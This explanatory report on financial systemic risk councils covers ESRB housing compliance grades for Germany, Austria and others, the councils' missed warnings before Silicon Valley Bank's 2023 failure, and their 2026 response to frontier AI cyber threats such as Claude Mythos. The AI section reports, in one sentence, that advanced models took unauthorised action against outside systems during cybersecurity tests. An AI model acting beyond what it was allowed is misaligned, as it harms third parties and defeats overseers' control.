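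New mortgage lending in Germany then dropped significantly from mid-2022 as interest rates rose, without any cap in place, and house prices in 2023 were on average about 8 percent lower than in 2022. When the ESRB published its grades in July 2024, two and a half years after the recommendation, it rated Germany "fully compliant". The scores below are calculated from the ESRB's published grades and weights. Three quarters of each score depends on what the country did or how well it explained doing nothing. The rest depends on whether its response was proportionate and its report was complete and on time.

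| What the ESRB asked for | What Germany did | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on loan-to-value ratios | No cap; explanation accepted | 0.97 | 1/3 |
| More bank capital | Two new buffers | 1.00 | 1/3 |
| Close monitoring | Monitoring with poor data | 0.78 | 1/6 |
| Income-based limits if needed | No limits; explanation accepted | 1.00 | 1/6 |

The scores add up to 0.95, and a total of 0.90 or more counts as fully compliant. Germany scored lower for its imperfect monitoring than for the limits it did not impose. If the assessors had rejected both explanations, the total would have been about 0.58, or "partially compliant". The assessment did not cover changes to the law, because Germany had until June 2025 to report on them.

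The assessors thought a cap would have been prudent and unlikely to do much harm, and they doubted that public statements could have the same effect. They still accepted Germany's explanation, because lending standards had not worsened, and graded the country "fully compliant". The grade does not show these doubts, or the ESRB's separate, earlier finding in 2023 that German policy only partially met its criteria. Both results can be right, because the 2023 assessment concerned whether Germany's policy was adequate for its housing risks, while the compliance grade concerned whether Germany had acted on the recommendation or justified not doing so.

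BaFin halved the housing buffer to 1 percent in May 2025.

### Austria capped mortgages, for a while

Austria did more to limit household borrowing and less to raise bank capital. The ESRB had warned it in 2016, but its lending standards were still not legally binding. It made them binding eight months after the recommendation of December 2021. From 1 August 2022 households could borrow at most 90 percent of a home's value, spend at most 40 percent of their income on debt payments and take at most 35 years to repay. Banks could exceed one of the limits on up to 20 percent of their lending, with a further exemption for small renovation loans. Banks that went beyond these allowances faced fines. In April 2023 the regulator relaxed the rules slightly, mainly for people who needed a bridging loan to buy one home before selling another.

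The ESRB had also asked for more capital against housing risk. Austria declined, arguing that it was already raising general buffers at its larger banks and that the new limits would address the risk. The assessors accepted this argument, and also accepted a possible loophole for people who buy property through a company. Austria got the same overall grade as Germany, which had chosen nearly the opposite measures.

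The share of new Austrian loans above the limits fell, as intended, and total new lending also fell a lot. But new lending fell in Germany too, which had no such limits, and so did the share of German loans worth more than the home. Rising interest rates probably account for much of the change in both countries. It is hard to say how much the Austrian limits added, or how they would have performed in a boom. Austria let them expire at the end of June 2025, less than three years after they took effect.

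### Compliance and risk

The six countries that received recommendations in 2019 went through several rounds of grading. The risk ratings in this table come from an ESRB report that The Unassuming Economist (2022) quotes.

| Country | Housing risk, February 2022 | Grade, February 2022 | Final grade, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Medium | Largely compliant | Largely compliant |
| Denmark | High | Largely compliant | Partially compliant |
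| Finland | Medium | Partially compliant | Fully compliant |
| Luxembourg | High | Fully compliant | Fully compliant |
| Netherlands | High | Partially compliant | Largely compliant |
| Sweden | High | Largely compliant | Fully compliant |

In February 2022 Luxembourg had the best grade of the six countries, but its housing risk was still high. In most of the six, prices had kept rising or had risen faster since 2019, and standards for new loans had improved little. The recommended measures may have been too weak or may have needed more time. They may also have kept things from getting worse, which the grades do not measure.

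Finland rose two grades without putting the recommended income-based limits into law. In 2022 the country's own supervisor, FIN-FSA, reported in *The European Systemic Risk Board issues warnings and recommendations to EU countries* that Finland had not done so. The final round covered only some of the original requests. One was that Finland activate binding limits, but the ESRB could not grade this because the necessary law still did not exist. Finland's grade therefore depended on the remaining request, for non-binding limits, which it had met.

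By contrast, the ESRB found Denmark "materially non-compliant" on two requests to activate or tighten measures in light of its monitoring. This was the final assessment under that recommendation, so no further grade was due.

By then, rising interest rates had ended the housing boom in most of Europe. The ESRB cautioned against reading this as success, because high household debt and other underlying weaknesses remained. Its next review, in February 2024, found that short-term risks had stopped growing or were growing more slowly in most countries, but that accumulated risks were still significant (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESRB publishes follow up report on vulnerability in the residential real estate*, 2024).

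### Whether publicity moves governments

The ESRB publishes some of its advice because, according to its *Recommendations* web page, it believes disclosure can help to foster compliance. Some evidence supports this. The six governments took at least some action on 13 of the 18 requests in the final round, and three governments improved their overall grade. Austria had no binding limits for years, then made its limits binding within months of a recommendation.

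Publicity may also help people inside a government who already want to act. A central bank governor who favours mortgage limits but cannot persuade the finance minister gains support when the ESRB says the same thing. The governor probably helped shape the warning, since national central banks hold most of the votes on the ESRB's board. The warning therefore gives the minister little new information, but it makes the governor's advice harder to dismiss as one institution's opinion.

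The case against the duty to act or explain starts with the political risk of acting. *Inaction in Macroprudential Supervision* (Schammo, 2019) discusses "inaction bias", the supposed tendency of authorities to put off tightening because the drawbacks are immediate and visible while the benefits are distant and uncertain. A minister who caps mortgages annoys buyers, builders and banks this year, and if the cap prevents a crash, nobody will see that it did. A bad grade from the ESRB several years later matters little by comparison, and a minister with a decent explanation may avoid one. The European Commission scored 0.19 on money market funds and still chose guidance over the law the ESRB wanted.

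Schammo also makes a fair case for waiting, since authorities often do not know whether a boom is dangerous, and tightening can cause losses that they cannot easily reverse. But a crash is hard to reverse too, so uncertainty can equally be a reason to act early. In the EU's banking union, the ECB shares the power to use some measures and can step in if national authorities hold back. This power covers bank capital but not mortgage caps, where political resistance is probably strongest.

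There appears to be no published statistical study of whether the countries the ESRB warned over housing tightened more than the others. Ehrmann and Schure (2020) assessed the effect of a different intervention, the ESRB's first public recommendation, which concerned foreign-currency loans.

A study of the housing warnings' effects would be difficult to do well. The ESRB warned countries because their risks were high and their measures looked weak. These countries were already under pressure at home and had more room to tighten than countries with strict rules, so they might well have tightened more than the rest even without a warning. Finland, for example, was already about to tighten in 2016. A simple comparison would attribute all of the extra tightening to the warnings. Comparing the warned countries with those that narrowly escaped a warning would be fairer, but only 13 of the 31 countries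 never received one, and few of those are likely to be close matches.

The ESRB sent Germany and Austria its recommendations ten weeks before publishing them, and both countries announced measures in that time. This timing suggests that a private recommendation can work, at least when publication is likely to follow. But capital buffers and lending rules take time to prepare, so both countries may have been working on them before the recommendations arrived.

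## Silicon Valley Bank and what the councils saw before March 2023

The ESRB spotted Europe's housing risks early but struggled to get governments to act. The American bank failures of March 2023 raise the question of whether the councils notice dangers in time at all. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology start-ups and their investors, failed on 10 March, nine days before the Swiss authorities arranged the sale of Credit Suisse. Each of the three councils had published an assessment of the main risks to the financial system in the six months before SVB failed.

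### How the bank failed

SVB's deposits tripled between 2020 and 2022, and the bank put a large share of the money into long-term Treasury and mortgage bonds, Good Morning America reported. These bonds were very unlikely to default, but they lost value as interest rates rose. If a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond yielding 1.5 percent, and new ten-year bonds then yield 4 percent, buyers will offer only about $80 for the old one. The bank will get its $100 back if it can hold the bond for ten years, but it will lose about $20 if it has to sell now.

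American accounting rules let a bank leave this loss out of its capital if it classifies the bond as "held to maturity". At the end of 2022, SVB had about $91 billion of bonds in this category, which would have sold for about $76 billion. The $15 billion difference was nearly as large as the bank's entire equity of about $16 billion.

SVB's depositors had more reason than most to worry about this. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits up to $250,000, and over 90 percent of SVB's deposits were above the limit, according to The Intercept (2023). A start-up that kept $5 million there to pay its staff had $4.75 million at risk. Many of the bank's start-up customers also had the same few investors, who could tell them all to withdraw their money on the same morning.

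On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold about $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, but regulators closed it first.

On Sunday 12 March, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which also had mostly uninsured deposits. That evening the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC guaranteed every deposit at both banks. The FDIC must normally deal with a failed bank at the lowest cost to its insurance fund, but the Treasury Secretary can waive this rule if following it would endanger the wider system. The FDIC estimates that it absorbed $16.7 billion of losses that uninsured depositors would otherwise have borne, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). The Federal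 Reserve also offered banks loans against the face value of their bonds so they would not have to sell them at a loss.

FSOC met by videoconference that Sunday. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's account, the members heard what the three agencies were doing to protect depositors. The account includes no decision by the council itself.

### What each council had written

FSOC came closest to describing the problem. Its *Annual Report* (2022), which the members approved twelve weeks before SVB failed, urged banks and supervisors to monitor how interest rates affected bank capital, including "the impact of unrealized losses on their securities portfolios". The council reported that long-term securities had grown from 8 percent of the largest banks' assets in 2014 to 14 percent, or about $3 trillion, in 2022. It also explained that bonds held to maturity could cause economic losses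 that the accounts did not show.

But the council also noted that banks had seen "significant growth in stable deposits", which might help offset the losses on their bonds because banks could be slow to raise the rates they paid depositors. That would help only as long as the depositors stayed. Neither the chapter on large banks nor the special section on interest rates mentions uninsured deposits, so the council described the losses without explaining that a run could force a bank to take them.

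The council gave the subject even less attention in its meetings. On 4 November 2022, a New York Fed official told members that financial conditions had tightened more that year than at any time since the financial crisis. According to FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2022), Yellen then said that the government bond market and investment funds concerned her most.

At the December meeting, the official who presented the annual report described key financial institutions as strong, with high capital and liquidity. He covered banks' interest rate risk in part of one sentence. According to FSOC's minutes for that day, Rohit Chopra, director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, warned about payment apps that hold money customers could rush to withdraw, lack deposit insurance, and may invest the money in assets that are hard to sell.

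FSOC's last regular meeting before Silicon Valley Bank failed was on 10 February 2023. It lasted about 80 minutes and covered the council's priorities for the year, banks' use of cloud computing and the guidance on designating nonbanks. The minutes contain no item on bond losses or deposits, but they summarise the members' discussions in only a line or two, so somebody may have raised the subject.

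The ESRB had gone further in one respect, by issuing a formal warning about the whole EU financial system on 22 September 2022. In it, the European Systemic Risk Board (2022) identified three severe risks: financial stress among companies and households, a sharp fall in asset prices, and weaker loans and profits at banks. It said falling prices could cause "large mark-to-market losses" and shortages of cash, but it did not connect this to the bonds banks held. Its main worry about banks was that borrowers would default. It told banks to plan for short-term liquidity risks but did not mention a run by depositors.

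The FSB was even vaguer, warning in its November 2022 annual report that rising interest rates and slower growth "could test" many old weaknesses in the financial system, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *FSB report warns of rising financial stability risk* (2022). For banks, it too stressed bad loans, because companies and households had borrowed so much.

| Part of the problem | FSOC | ESRB | FSB |
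|---|---|---|---|
| Rising rates cut the value of banks' bonds | Named precisely | Named in general terms | Named in general terms |
| Uninsured depositors could leave at once | Missed | Missed, apart from general advice on liquidity | Apparently missed |
| Both weaknesses at the same mid-sized banks | Missed | Missed | Apparently missed |

The ESRB was not responsible for American banks, so it would be unfair to fault it for missing SVB. But depositors in any country could run on a bank with losses on its bonds, and the warning would have been more useful to European supervisors if it had described such a run.

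### FSOC had published the missing figures in 2018

FSOC examined uninsured deposits in 2018, when Zions, a bank based in Utah, asked the council to release it from its status as a systemically important company. *Proposed Decision of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2018) compared uninsured deposits at mid-sized banks to judge how quickly depositors might leave Zions. The news site The Lever found the comparison after SVB failed. SVB ranked first, with more than 90 percent of its deposits uninsured, against an average of 44 percent for the others. First Republic, another Californian bank, was third with 67 percent. The council also cited research by FDIC economists, who had found that uninsured accounts at one troubled bank emptied 92 percent faster than other accounts.

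In 2018 this was not yet a warning about SVB, because interest rates had not risen sharply and the bank had not yet bought most of its bonds. The council was also using the figures to make a decision about Zions. Still, it had published information about the half of the problem that it left out in 2022.

In 2019 Martin Gruenberg, then on the FDIC's board, said that regional banks had received too little attention and that their reliance on uninsured deposits could have "potential systemic consequences" if one failed. Fortune (2023) cited the speech after the collapse. By 2022 Gruenberg was running the FDIC and had a vote on the council. That December he put American banks' unrealised losses at $690 billion, up 47 percent in one quarter, according to FedFin's *FDIC, FRB-NY Highlight AOCI Losses*. Two weeks later, when council members commented on the annual report, he welcomed its passages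 on nonbanks, digital assets, climate and clearing houses, according to the minutes.

Gruenberg's warning about both issues was right but came much too late, in a speech to bankers on 6 March 2023, four days before SVB closed (RegReport, 2023). He said that unrealised losses, by then $620 billion, had meaningfully reduced banks' capital, and he told the bankers to watch their deposits.

### Why nobody acted on the annual report

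Analysts at the consultancy FedFin (2022) wrote that the passage on unrealised losses surprised them, because the council and the Federal Reserve had long been comfortable with the rules for large banks. The council asked supervisors to focus their monitoring on the problem, but it did not name a bank, a level of losses that would be too high or a date for reporting back, so a supervisor could follow the advice without changing what it was already doing.

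The advice was also one item among many. The council listed 14 vulnerabilities in 2022 and made four of them priorities: the Treasury market, nonbanks, climate and digital assets. Banks' bond losses were not among the four. The bank supervisors who received the advice also sat on the council and had supplied much of its data, so they learned little from its report.

Timing partly excuses the council. By December 2022 SVB already had the losses, and the twelve weeks before it failed were a short time to fix a bank. Raising capital was the obvious remedy, but SVB set off the run by announcing its plan to do so. A warning would have been most useful in 2021, when the bank was still buying the bonds. The Federal Reserve's stress tests didn't help either. The council had recommended that such tests allow for plausible extreme events, but interest rates fell in the main severe scenario the Federal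 Reserve published in February 2023.

FSOC's powers were weak here as well. It could not designate SVB because the bank already belonged to a bank holding company. It can approve drastic measures against a bank that gravely threatens the financial system only if the bank has at least $250 billion in assets, and SVB had about $209 billion. The council could have recommended tougher standards for all banks with many uninsured deposits, using the procedure it had tried on money market funds, but it did not.

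### The 2018 law

The Dodd-Frank Act originally applied the stricter rules to banks with more than $50 billion in assets, which would have included SVB. In 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide what to require of banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. SVB's president, Greg Becker, had lobbied for lighter rules, citing the "low risk profile" of the bank's activities. In 2019 the Federal Reserve used its discretion to relax the rules considerably. SVB did not have to hold the full stock of liquid assets required of the biggest banks, or subtract losses on bonds it held for sale when calculating its regulatory capital. It had not yet faced a supervisory stress test when it failed.

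The Roosevelt Institute's *How 2018 Regulatory Rollbacks Set the Stage* argues that the law made the collapse more likely. According to RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review concluded more cautiously that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

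That caution seems justified. SVB's customers tried to withdraw about $142 billion in two days, and no existing liquidity rule anywhere would have prepared a bank for that. Counting losses on the bonds it held for sale would have cut its capital by about $2.5 billion, but the $15 billion loss on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity would still not have counted. Earlier stress tests and closer attention might have helped more, because they could have stopped the bank from taking on so much risk as it grew.

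### A failure of supervision or a gap between supervisors

The law professor Gelpern, in *Silicon Rhymes with Savings and Loan (and It's a Ratchet)*, calls SVB "a badly run, badly supervised specialty bank". If that fully explains SVB's failure, we can learn little about systemic risk councils from it. Unlike AIG's swaps unit, which fell between regulators, SVB had a primary federal supervisor, the Federal Reserve, with the power to make it hold more capital, hedge its bonds or find other deposits.

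The Federal Reserve (2023) largely accepted this account. Its review blamed SVB's management first, then its own supervisors, who had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew and had done too little about the problems they found. When SVB failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. KQED reported that the review also blamed the looser rules of 2019 and a shift towards less assertive supervision. Michael Barr, who led the review, had become the Federal Reserve's head of supervision only in July 2022, so these criticisms fell mostly on his predecessor. The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, replied that the review should have blamed inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rapid rate increases instead of the 2018 law. Rising rates explain when SVB failed, but nearly all other American banks survived the same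 rates.

The defence works well for SVB alone, but less well for what happened next, because the run spread to banks that looked similar. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion in First Republic to keep it open, but it failed on 1 May. The Federal Reserve supervised SVB, while the FDIC was the main federal supervisor of both Signature and First Republic. Each agency could examine its own banks thoroughly without asking how a run on one would affect the others. Quartz pointed out that neither SVB nor Signature had been on the FSB's list of systemically important global banks or the Federal Reserve's latest list for stress tests, yet the government invoked an exception for systemic risk to guarantee their deposits. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, later found that the guarantee had likely helped to prevent further instability.

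The Federal Reserve could have prevented SVB's failure by itself, but somebody had to compare mid-sized banks across agencies, and FSOC was the obvious body to do it. After the failures, the Federal Reserve described the danger of falling bond values combined with many uninsured deposits in a supervision report covered by the ABA Banking Journal. FSOC also began to assess how sensitive uninsured deposits were. Congress has since passed a law requiring a failed bank's regulator to report on its own supervision, which should improve the supervision of individual banks more than the comparison of banks across agencies.

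FSOC could have made the comparison earlier without new powers. Banks report their uninsured deposits and the market value of their bonds every quarter, so the council's staff could have repeated the 2018 exercise and added a column for bond losses. Publishing the result might have started a run, but the council could have discussed it in a closed meeting with the heads of all three federal bank supervisors present.

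## Frontier AI as a threat to the financial system in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, announced Claude Mythos, a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. Banks depend on that software, so the councils faced a new danger. SVB had a supervisor with the power to make it safer, but AI developers fall outside the regulatory perimeter (the set of firms a regulator may lawfully supervise) of nearly every council member. The councils could press banks to defend themselves, but had to leave it to others to restrain the companies making the models.

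### Finding out what Mythos could do

Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. Retail Banker International reports that the company gave access to about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could fix the flaws the model found, and that it agreed to a White House request not to distribute the model more widely. By May, large American banks were hurrying to repair scores of weaknesses, while euro area banks still had no access. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's bank supervision arm, told them this was "not an excuse for inaction", as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026).

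The FSB was well placed to help, since its members included authorities with access to the model's results and authorities without. In April it began collecting what they knew. Tiff Macklem, Governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB's main risk-monitoring committee, said there was no immediate attack or crisis, but that the FSB would share its information so that all members had the right facts (Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos*). In May Reuters reported that Anthropic would brief the FSB at Andrew Bailey's request. The FSB can't compel an AI company to give it information, so it depended on Anthropic's willingness to share and on its members' own contacts.

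On 10 June the FSB (2026) published 12 sound practices for financial firms that use AI, and asked for comments by 22 July. The first four concern governance, such as the board's role in deciding how much AI to adopt. The next six cover an AI system from selection to daily use. They include checks on the data, performance tests, human oversight, and a preference for systems whose results people can explain (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The last two cover cyber risk and outside suppliers. The practices are not an international standard, and the FSB stated that it had not written them for the new risks from frontier models, though some would help with those risks.

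The practices leave a large gap because they help a bank manage AI it has chosen to adopt, while an attacker's AI can harm a bank that has adopted none. The United States had asked for the list of practices as head of the G20 that year. The FSB produced it faster than usual, but Mythos appeared while the work was under way.

### Why the ESRB called the risk systemic

The ESRB's General Board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System*. On 25 June the board adopted the *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (ESRB/2026/3). The ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee had already reported on AI and systemic risk in general, but the warning deals only with cyberattacks.

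When a researcher finds a serious software flaw, the software's maker usually gets 90 days to release a fix before the researcher makes the flaw public. Banks then test the fix and install it. Until recently, an attacker who learned of the flaw needed days or weeks of expert work to write an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to break in. The ESRB found that frontier models can write one in minutes or hours.

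Patches can also help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Suppose a bank needs five days to test a patch for its payment system, and an attacker with a frontier model needs six hours to derive an exploit from it. The bank is then exposed for more than four and a half days, even though it has followed good practice. It could skip the tests, but a bad patch can also stop the system. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the ESRB note behind the warning, cites estimates that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. After its June plenary, the FSB (2026) also cautioned that rushed patching could add to the problem.

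The number of flaws matters too. Banks rank flaws by severity and fix the worst first, which works when few are critical. If a model finds hundreds of critical flaws in a month, the ranking no longer helps much, and attackers can combine minor flaws that a bank has not yet fixed to mount a serious attack.

The ESRB based its assessment of what the models can do partly on a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34 percent of it on average, and the latest models in spring 2026 could complete all of it. The test doesn't show whether the models could breach a bank with a security team watching, and the ESRB acknowledged that there was little data from real use. But the improvement came within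 months, and the ESRB reasonably expected other developers to catch up.

An attack on one bank would not be systemic if other banks could take over its business, but the ESRB worried about two ways an attack could do wider damage. Many banks use the same cloud providers, operating systems and open-source code, so one flaw can expose them all at once. Some institutions, such as payment systems and clearing houses, have no ready substitute. If people cannot make payments for several days, they may start to doubt banks that the attack never touched and move their money elsewhere.

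In the mildest of the ESRB's three hypothetical scenarios, criminals use frontier models against small banks and crypto companies. Some crypto companies go bankrupt and one bank enters resolution, but the financial system keeps working. In the most severe scenario, the whole system is disrupted. The ESRB did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

### Three imbalances and a dilemma about access

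The ESRB expected frontier models to widen three existing asymmetries. The first is between countries. Nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the French company Mistral is the only prominent one based in the EU, so a foreign government could cut off European banks' access to these models or use it as leverage. The second is between attackers and defenders. An attacker can use a new model at once and needs only one way in, while a bank must test its changes, wait for suppliers and protect old systems designed without security in mind. The third is between large and small institutions. Security tools and specialists cost a small bank nearly as much as a big one, and a weak bank can endanger others connected to it.

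The ESRB's case depends mostly on the imbalance between attackers and defenders. It accepts that frontier models will probably help defenders more in the long run, as they find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them, but the next few years are in dispute. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, also finds that the costs may favour attackers, but that the outcome depends on who can use the best models, how much computing power they have and what they stand to gain. In June the three EU supervisory authorities had reported relatively few cybersecurity incidents among financial firms, which suggests that existing defences were coping. That is weak reassurance because most attackers did not yet have the best models.

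This creates a dilemma that the ESRB did not resolve. It wanted the EU and its member states to have adequate and timely access to new models, and it objected to arrangements that favour certain countries or types of institution. But it also expected criminals to obtain comparable models eventually, perhaps through leaks or theft, and each new user makes a leak more likely. Opening access to every European bank would narrow the first and third imbalances but might worsen the second. The warning does not propose, for example, that a few public agencies test shared software for all banks. The note suggests only that existing industry schemes for sharing the burden could be extended to frontier models.

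### A warning without an addressee

The ESRB describes ESRB/2026/3 as a warning "of a general nature", so it names no single government or authority as the recipient. The ESRB wants supervisors to protect payment and settlement systems and make sure bank boards take the risk seriously. It wants public and private operators of those systems to review their security. It also calls for cooperation among banks, authorities, security firms, software makers and AI developers.

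The ESRB's warning places no binding requirements on AI developers, whether to test models before release, report dangerous abilities or give European authorities early access. The ESRB can address only public bodies, so it could not have ordered Anthropic to do anything. But it could have sent a recommendation to the European Commission, which has powers over developers under the EU's AI Act, and the Commission would then have had to act or explain why it had not. The note describes the Act as a possible way to address some of the concerns. Instead of making a recommendation, the ESRB promised to reassess the risk every quarter and consider further action if needed.

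Even so, this warning is much more precise than the ESRB's general one of September 2022. The ESRB described the cause, how it could harm the financial system, and which institutions are most exposed. But it didn't include any measure of success, such as how quickly a bank should be able to install an emergency patch, or the date by which it should be able to do so.

### The EU's framework for cyber incidents

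In December 2021 the ESRB adopted recommendation ESRB/2021/17, which asked the EU supervisory authorities to build a framework for coordinating financial authorities' response to a major cross-border cyber incident. A bank supervisor, a central bank and a cybersecurity agency might each respond sensibly but still interfere with one another. For instance, the supervisor might tell a bank to disconnect from a payment system while the central bank is trying to keep payments moving. The framework gives them contact points and a way to share information, so they can judge together whether an incident threatens the financial system.

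The ESRB wanted it working by January 2025. The authorities set up the contact points and held drills and a workshop. They also had to report on legal and practical obstacles by July 2025. In June 2026 the ESRB graded that report "largely compliant", which works out at 0.775 out of 1 on its scale, with 90% of the weight on the analysis of obstacles and 10% on punctual, complete reporting.

As with the housing grades, the grade is more favourable than the assessors' comments. They found the analysis rather theoretical, because nobody had yet used the framework in a real incident and the authorities had held few exercises. They wanted more resources for it and saw a case for a clear shared mandate. They also doubted that the report was detailed enough for the Commission to base a law on. Their information went up to December 2025, four months before Mythos. In the warning, adopted the same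 month as the grade came out, the ESRB nonetheless called the framework a "valuable and operational platform". It is operational in that the contacts exist, but nobody knows whether it would work if several banks lost their systems on the same morning.

### The ECB's demand for action plans

The most concrete demand came from a primary regulator. On 7 July Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the euro area's most significant banks (*Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch, 2026). She told each of them to assess the threat and submit an action plan by 31 October 2026. The plan had to include funding, named responsibilities and dates. She based the request on the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial firms to manage the risks of their technology.

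In the short term, the ECB wanted banks to apply more patches and apply them faster, protect systems exposed to the internet, improve monitoring and check that their suppliers could keep up. Later, they should replace outdated systems and rehearse recovery from fast, widespread attacks. Banks also had to address weaknesses ECB inspectors had already found. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027. Its supervisors would discuss each plan with the bank, then compare all the plans and share what they learned. FSOC had failed to make a similar comparison of mid-sized American banks before SVB collapsed.

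The dates don't support crediting the ESRB's warning for this letter. The ESRB published the warning on the same day as the letter, and the text it had adopted on 25 June already cites the ECB's request and the October deadline, so the ECB had decided on its demand before the warning was public. The two institutions evidently coordinated, which is easy when the ECB's President chairs the ESRB and the ECB provides the ESRB's staff. The warning gave Buch's letter some extra authority but probably had little other effect.

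The letter also left out the banks that the ESRB considered the weak links, because it applies only to the largest banks, which generally have the most money and specialists. A&O Shearman expected national supervisors to make similar demands of smaller banks (*ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026). Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the EU supervisory authorities supported the warning and said they were working with national authorities to clarify what they expect of firms.

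### Bailey's letters to the G20

The FSB's chair raised the release of the models themselves. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, published on 31 August, Bailey (2026) warned about frontier AI and a possible disorderly fall in markets. His main request, as the FSB (2026) summarised it, was for governments to take steps, as a priority, to support the safe and responsible release and deployment of models. Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey thought many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced AI. Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that he also urged banks and technology companies to prepare for several firms losing service at once.

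By then, Martin notes, advanced models had taken unauthorised action against outside systems during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. The ESRB had written mainly about criminals using the models, not about a developer losing control of one during a test. Better patching helps against both risks, but only developers can make their own tests safer.

Bailey sent his request to finance ministers and central bank governors, who seldom regulate AI companies. Unlike bank supervisors, ministers can at least take the matter to colleagues who do, or to parliament. Bailey also did not say what a safe release requires, and the FSB was still considering what it could do within its own mandate.

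Bailey's letter also warned that investors had borrowed more to buy shares at high prices, which rested partly on optimism about AI, and that this could make a fall in the market worse. The FSB's members have expertise in this older kind of financial risk and legal powers to address it, since they supervise the banks that lend to such investors. In October Bailey wrote to the G20 again before its meeting in Bangkok. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) lists AI among the risks he highlighted, along with private credit and volatile government bonds.

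### FSOC's limited reach

FSOC set up an AI working group in December 2025, before these events began, and has also run an AI Innovation Series. Unlike the ESRB, it cannot issue formal warnings, and it cannot designate Anthropic or OpenAI because they are not financial companies. It could perhaps use section 120 to recommend tougher security standards for banks, but bank regulators can already set those.

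FSOC has one advantage over the other councils. Its chair, the Treasury Secretary, sits in the cabinet of the country where most frontier developers are based. An American administration can restrict a model's release or export, as the current one has done. But that power belongs to the government, and the Secretary can argue for using it without convening FSOC.

### How quickly the councils moved, and who changed course

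| Date in 2026 | Body | Step | Who was supposed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | FSB | Began collecting information on Mythos | Its own members |
| 15 May | UK Treasury, Bank of England, Financial Conduct Authority | Told firms to plan for attacks that use frontier AI | British firms |
| 10 June | FSB | Proposed 12 sound practices | Financial firms, voluntarily |
| 7 July | ESRB | Published its warning | Supervisors and financial firms, with no deadline |
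| 7 July | ECB | Requested action plans | The largest euro area banks, by 31 October |
| 31 August | FSB chair | Asked for safe release of models | G20 governments, voluntarily |

The ESRB moved quickly by its own standards. It adopted its warning within three months of the announcement of Mythos and published it 12 days later, a much shorter delay than for its housing recommendations to Germany and Austria. But the British authorities had issued a joint statement nearly six weeks before the ESRB adopted its warning. They judged that current models already exceeded a skilled human practitioner at cyberattacks, and worked faster and at lower cost, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). Three bodies in one country can agree on a text sooner than a board of 37 voting members. Bailey was involved in the British statement as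 Governor of the Bank of England, and his letter to the G20 about frontier AI, as chair of the FSB, came more than three months later.

Banks changed their plans because a supervisor told them to, or because they had seen what Mythos found in their systems. Any effect of the councils on the developers is harder to find. Anthropic agreed to briefings, including one for the European Commission, but Anthropic and OpenAI had decided to limit access to their cyber models before the ESRB or Bailey called for any action. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) mentions that the Commission also published a paper on AI-powered threats around the time of the ESRB's warning.

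Anthropic later extended its access scheme to some European institutions, though not in every member state. According to the ESRB's note, the company had suspended the affected models for all customers by July, citing American export controls. The suspension kept the models from some potential attackers, but also from banks that had been using them to find flaws in their own systems.

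## What independent reviews say about the councils

Few of the people who have reviewed the councils' overall record were complete outsiders. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, is an exception because it has no seat on FSOC. The ESRB's latest reviewers worked under its first vice-chair, and a former chair of the FSB has led the review of whether the FSB's members carry out its reforms.

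### FSOC's mission and its powers

GAO's *Financial Regulation* (2016) concludes that FSOC's powers do not match its mission. Auditors studied laws and agency documents, interviewed officials, and held discussion groups with former regulators, industry representatives and other experts. Congress told the council to respond to threats to the whole system, but when a threat comes from a practice that hundreds of firms share, such as relying on uninsured deposits, the council can only recommend action. GAO added that it may be hard to hold the council accountable for a job it lacks the tools to do.

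In 2016, GAO asked Congress to consider changing FSOC's mission, its authority, or the missions and authority of its member agencies. Congress could therefore also have closed the gap between FSOC's mission and its authority by narrowing the mission. By February 2025, nobody had introduced a bill to make any of these changes. The FSOC Improvement Act would make designation harder.

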